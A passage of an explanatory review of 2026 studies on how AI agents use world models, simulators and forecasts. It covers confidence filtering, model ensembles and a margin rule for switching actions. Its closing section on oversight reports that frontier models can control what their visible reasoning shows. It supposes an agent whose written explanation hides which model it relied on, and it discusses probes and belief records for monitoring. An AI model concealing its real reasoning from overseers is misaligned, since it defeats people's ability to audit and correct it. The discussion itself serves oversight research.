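In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that handle both images and text try out an action in a simulator before carrying it out. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, find places in a realistic 3D scene, move objects with a robot arm, and push boxes onto targets. For these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its forecasts were accurate and the agents did not have to decide which prediction to believe.

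Six of the nine models succeeded less often with the simulator than without it, even though its forecasts were accurate. One did equally well, and the other two gained only 1 or 2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its average success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. GPT-5 used it in 21 percent of tasks, and its average rose from 47 to 48 percent. The forecasts could help, since GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77 to 89 percent.

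The researchers also asked the models questions about pictures and gave them a video generator as the simulator. GPT-5 never used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than about one point.

Qian and colleagues found that agents succeeded less often when they ran more simulations. This might be because agents simulate more when they are stuck on hard tasks, but that can't explain why success fell further when the researchers required agents to simulate every action before taking it. Agents often looped, making new plans without carrying any of them out. They also tended to simulate only the plan they already favoured, looking for confirmation. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and keeping the one whose predictions best match what the agent observes, which an agent with two conflicting models would also need to do.

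OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, so the usage rates may be out of date. The experiment still shows that an agent can have a correct forecast and use it poorly.

### Withholding doubtful forecasts

An agent might do better if it saw only the forecasts most likely to be right. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the WorldEvolver program. In it, a language model forecasts what the agent will observe after a proposed action, using records of similar actions and rules drawn from the model's earlier mistakes. The agent sees the forecast only if its confidence score reaches a threshold.

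The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the language model gave to each token, or piece of text, in the forecast. It can be high even when the model gave an important word a low probability. Suppose a forecast has 20 tokens, and the model gives 19 routine ones a probability of 0.99 but the word "open", in "the door is open", only 0.3. The score is the 20th root of the product of these probabilities, which is still about 0.93.

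The researchers tested agents on 134 household tasks (ALFWorld) and 90 science tasks (ScienceWorld), all described in text. An agent had five attempts at each task, and the task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting the agent to reason. The last three columns give the percentage of tasks solved.

| Language model | Tasks | Agent | No forecasts | All forecasts | Confident forecasts only |
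|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Household | ReAct | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Household | ReflAct | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Science | ReAct | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Science | ReflAct | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Household | ReAct | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Household | ReflAct | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Science | ReAct | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
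| GPT-5.4-mini | Science | ReflAct | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

Withholding doubtful forecasts worked better than showing all of them in every case. Compared with providing no forecasts, it helped Gemma in all four settings but GPT-5.4-mini in only two. The differences for GPT-5.4-mini were two to four tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap in every setting, so the results don't show whether the forecasts helped or hurt it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model can already predict the effects of its actions well enough that a separate forecast adds little.

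They also found that prediction and planning are only loosely connected. Clearing Gemma's memory before each sequence of actions cut the share of exactly correct predictions on the science tasks from 52 to 21 percent. In the planning test, clearing it before each task changed the success rate by at most about one point. One reason is that the agent could still learn over its five attempts. Another is that a wrong prediction does no harm unless it leads the agent to do something it can't recover from.

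### Ensembles of models that disagree

Engineers often train several copies of a world model from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The copies may all be fairly good, but they share an ontology and many mistakes. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that at most 28 percent of the error was independent between copies trained with the same recipe.

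Averaging copies of a model can't remove the errors they share. If three copies have 80 percent of their average squared error in common, averaging them removes only about 13 percent of the total. Even so, averaging three copies' scores for each plan beat using a single copy in 16 of 18 configurations, with a median gain of 2.2 percentage points. Making each copy with a different recipe increased the gain in all six comparisons.

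Disagreement is also a poor warning in unfamiliar conditions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured how well disagreement ranks predictions from most to least accurate, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. It found a score of 0.678 for actions like those the agent normally takes on its task, but 0.027 for random actions. When an agent tries something unusual, it leaves the range in which the models were tested. That is where it most needs a warning, but the copies may all be wrong together.

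More accurate predictions can lead to worse plans. In *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), a simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre arena with 12 obstacles, four of them moving. An ensemble of three models had a 39 percent lower squared prediction error than a single learned model. But with the same planning program, the collision rate was 38 percent with the ensemble and 14 percent with the single model. The planner compares 50 sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost, so errors about a few routes with low predicted costs can matter more than the average error.

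A cautious planner could penalise plans on which the copies disagree, much as robust planning guards against the worst model. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) found that some penalties raised success on three simulated tasks, but every penalty lowered it on a fourth. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, a penalty reduced the median gain from 2.2 to 1.6 points when the researchers scored fixed sets of plans. On the one task where they let the agent replan, the penalty raised success from 90.8 to 92.0 percent. An engineer would therefore have to test the penalty on each new task.

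### A language model corrected by a transition model

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) comes closest to testing two world models against each other. One is a language model's own expectation of what its action will do, and the other is a small neural network that Song and Cai trained on recorded transitions from the environment. The tasks involve workflows, software tools, shared resources and repairs, and each consists of linked steps that may be pending, active, completed, failed or skipped.

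Before the agent acts, the program compares which steps each model expects to change.

1. Suppose the language model expects steps A and B to change, and the network expects B and C.
2. They agree on one step out of the three that either mentions, so their agreement is 1/3.
3. If agreement is high, the agent goes ahead. If it is moderate, the program raises its estimate of the action's risk.
4. If agreement is low, the program shows the language model the network's prediction, and the language model revises its expectation or chooses another action.

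This formula can assign perfect agreement to two contradictory predictions. If the language model predicts that a repair will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, both predict that the same step will change, so the agreement is 1.

The combined system completed 83.8 percent of tasks. A language model that replanned as it went completed 66.8 percent, and the best planner using only the network completed 62.5 percent. However, these figures come from a simulator that imitates GPT-4o-mini. When Song and Cai ran the real GPT-4o-mini on the same four kinds of task, it completed every task with or without the network. The network reduced the share of steps whose status the language model predicted wrongly from 17.6 to 3.5 percent, but the system used about 20 percent more tokens. In another test, where the real model had to follow links in a knowledge graph, the network raised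 success from 83.3 to 87.2 percent and token use by about 75 percent.

This still differs from the valve agent's problem because both predictors describe the same steps in the same terms. Song and Cai had also trained the network on the environment's true behaviour, so they had good reason to trust it over the other predictor. They acknowledge that the method may not work if the network is systematically biased.

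### Trusting a model for one comparison

An agent can judge whether a model is reliable enough for the choice at hand without deciding whether it is reliable in general. *Second Thoughts* (2026) compares each proposed plan with the action the agent would otherwise take. When the agent used this check while gathering training experience, it later succeeded at precise manipulation 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when it planned without the check.

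Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, turn this idea into a rule with a guarantee. Let S be the improvement that a world model predicts from switching to a new action, B an allowance for the model's error about that comparison, and ξ an allowance for having run only a limited number of simulations. The agent switches only if

S − B − ξ > 0.

Suppose the reservoir controller normally releases half the water, and a model predicts that holding it would score 6 points more. If B is 4 and ξ is 1, the margin is 1 and the controller switches to holding the water. If the predicted improvement is 4 points instead, the margin is −1, so the controller keeps its usual plan and the comparison may be tested further.

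In the simplest version, an engineer sets B from past comparisons whose true results are known. With 99 of these, the engineer sorts the model's errors by size and sets B to the 90th smallest. The error in a new comparison will then exceed B at most 10 percent of the time if the new comparison comes from the same kind of situation as the old ones. That condition would not hold for a storm unlike any on record.

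Zhu and colleagues also prove that an agent's ordinary records may not show whether its world model or its way of choosing caused a bad result, because the answer can depend on an action the agent never tried. They built 400 pairs of small artificial worlds with this property. A program given only the records identified the cause 50 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. It was right every time after enough trials of the missing action. In a separate test on 11,520 decisions, the share of harmful switches was 5.1 percent when the agent accepted every predicted improvement and 0.3 percent when it used the rule.

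A further test of the Dual-Frontier rule used three benchmarks in which an agent has to call software tools correctly. A world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revision to each call. With Llama 3.1 8B as the agent, average success was 63.5 percent without revisions, 50.8 percent when the agent accepted every revision, 80.1 percent when it accepted only those the world model proposed consistently, and 91.6 percent with the Dual-Frontier rule.

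These benchmarks suited the rule unusually well. On the NexusRaven benchmark, the agent's own calls were right 56.3 percent of the time and the revised calls 63.2 percent. The rule only chooses between the two, yet it was right 98.1 percent of the time, so at least one of the two calls must have been right that often. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one would have been right only about 84 percent of the time. Two world models fitted to the same data would probably share more of their mistakes, so choosing between them would improve accuracy less.

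An engineer could calculate a margin from each of two conflicting world models, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this case. Suppose one model predicts that a switch will gain 6 points and the other that it will lose 6, each with a total error allowance of 4. The switch would then gain at least 2 points according to the first model and lose at least 2 according to the second. At least one allowance must be too small, which is a good reason to keep the usual plan and investigate.

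### What an overseer can see

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All of this is easier if the overseer can tell which world model an agent used to make a decision. The overseer would naturally look at the reasoning that a language model writes out before it acts. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A valve agent could therefore use the particle model for a crucial step and write an explanation that mentions only the continuous model.

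Overseers might instead look inside the network. *That's Deprecated!* reports that a simple program trained on a large model's internal activity can detect when stored knowledge conflicts with a supplied text. Predicting which source the model will follow is harder. *Memory vs. Context?* describes work by Li and colleagues on attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. Some heads favour the supplied text and others favour stored knowledge, but they can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so an overseer can't assume that a head will play the same role from one test to the next.

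An agent can also keep an explicit record of what it believes about the world. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) had agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini update such a record after every action, and compared it with the true state of three artificial environments. They studied failed runs near the difficulty at which the agents began to fail, selecting those in which the record went wrong and the agent also attempted an impossible action. The record went wrong first in 71 to 78 percent of these runs, typically two steps earlier, and the impossible action came first in at most 3 percent. An overseer watching the record would therefore often have had some warning. In a real plant nobody knows the complete true state, but an overseer could still compare the record with the gauges.

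World models that run as separate programs are easier to monitor because software can log each use. Qian and colleagues could therefore count how often their agents consulted the simulator. But they also found that the agents often discounted its forecasts and became more confident in their original, mistaken beliefs, so a log entry does not prove that the forecast influenced the action.
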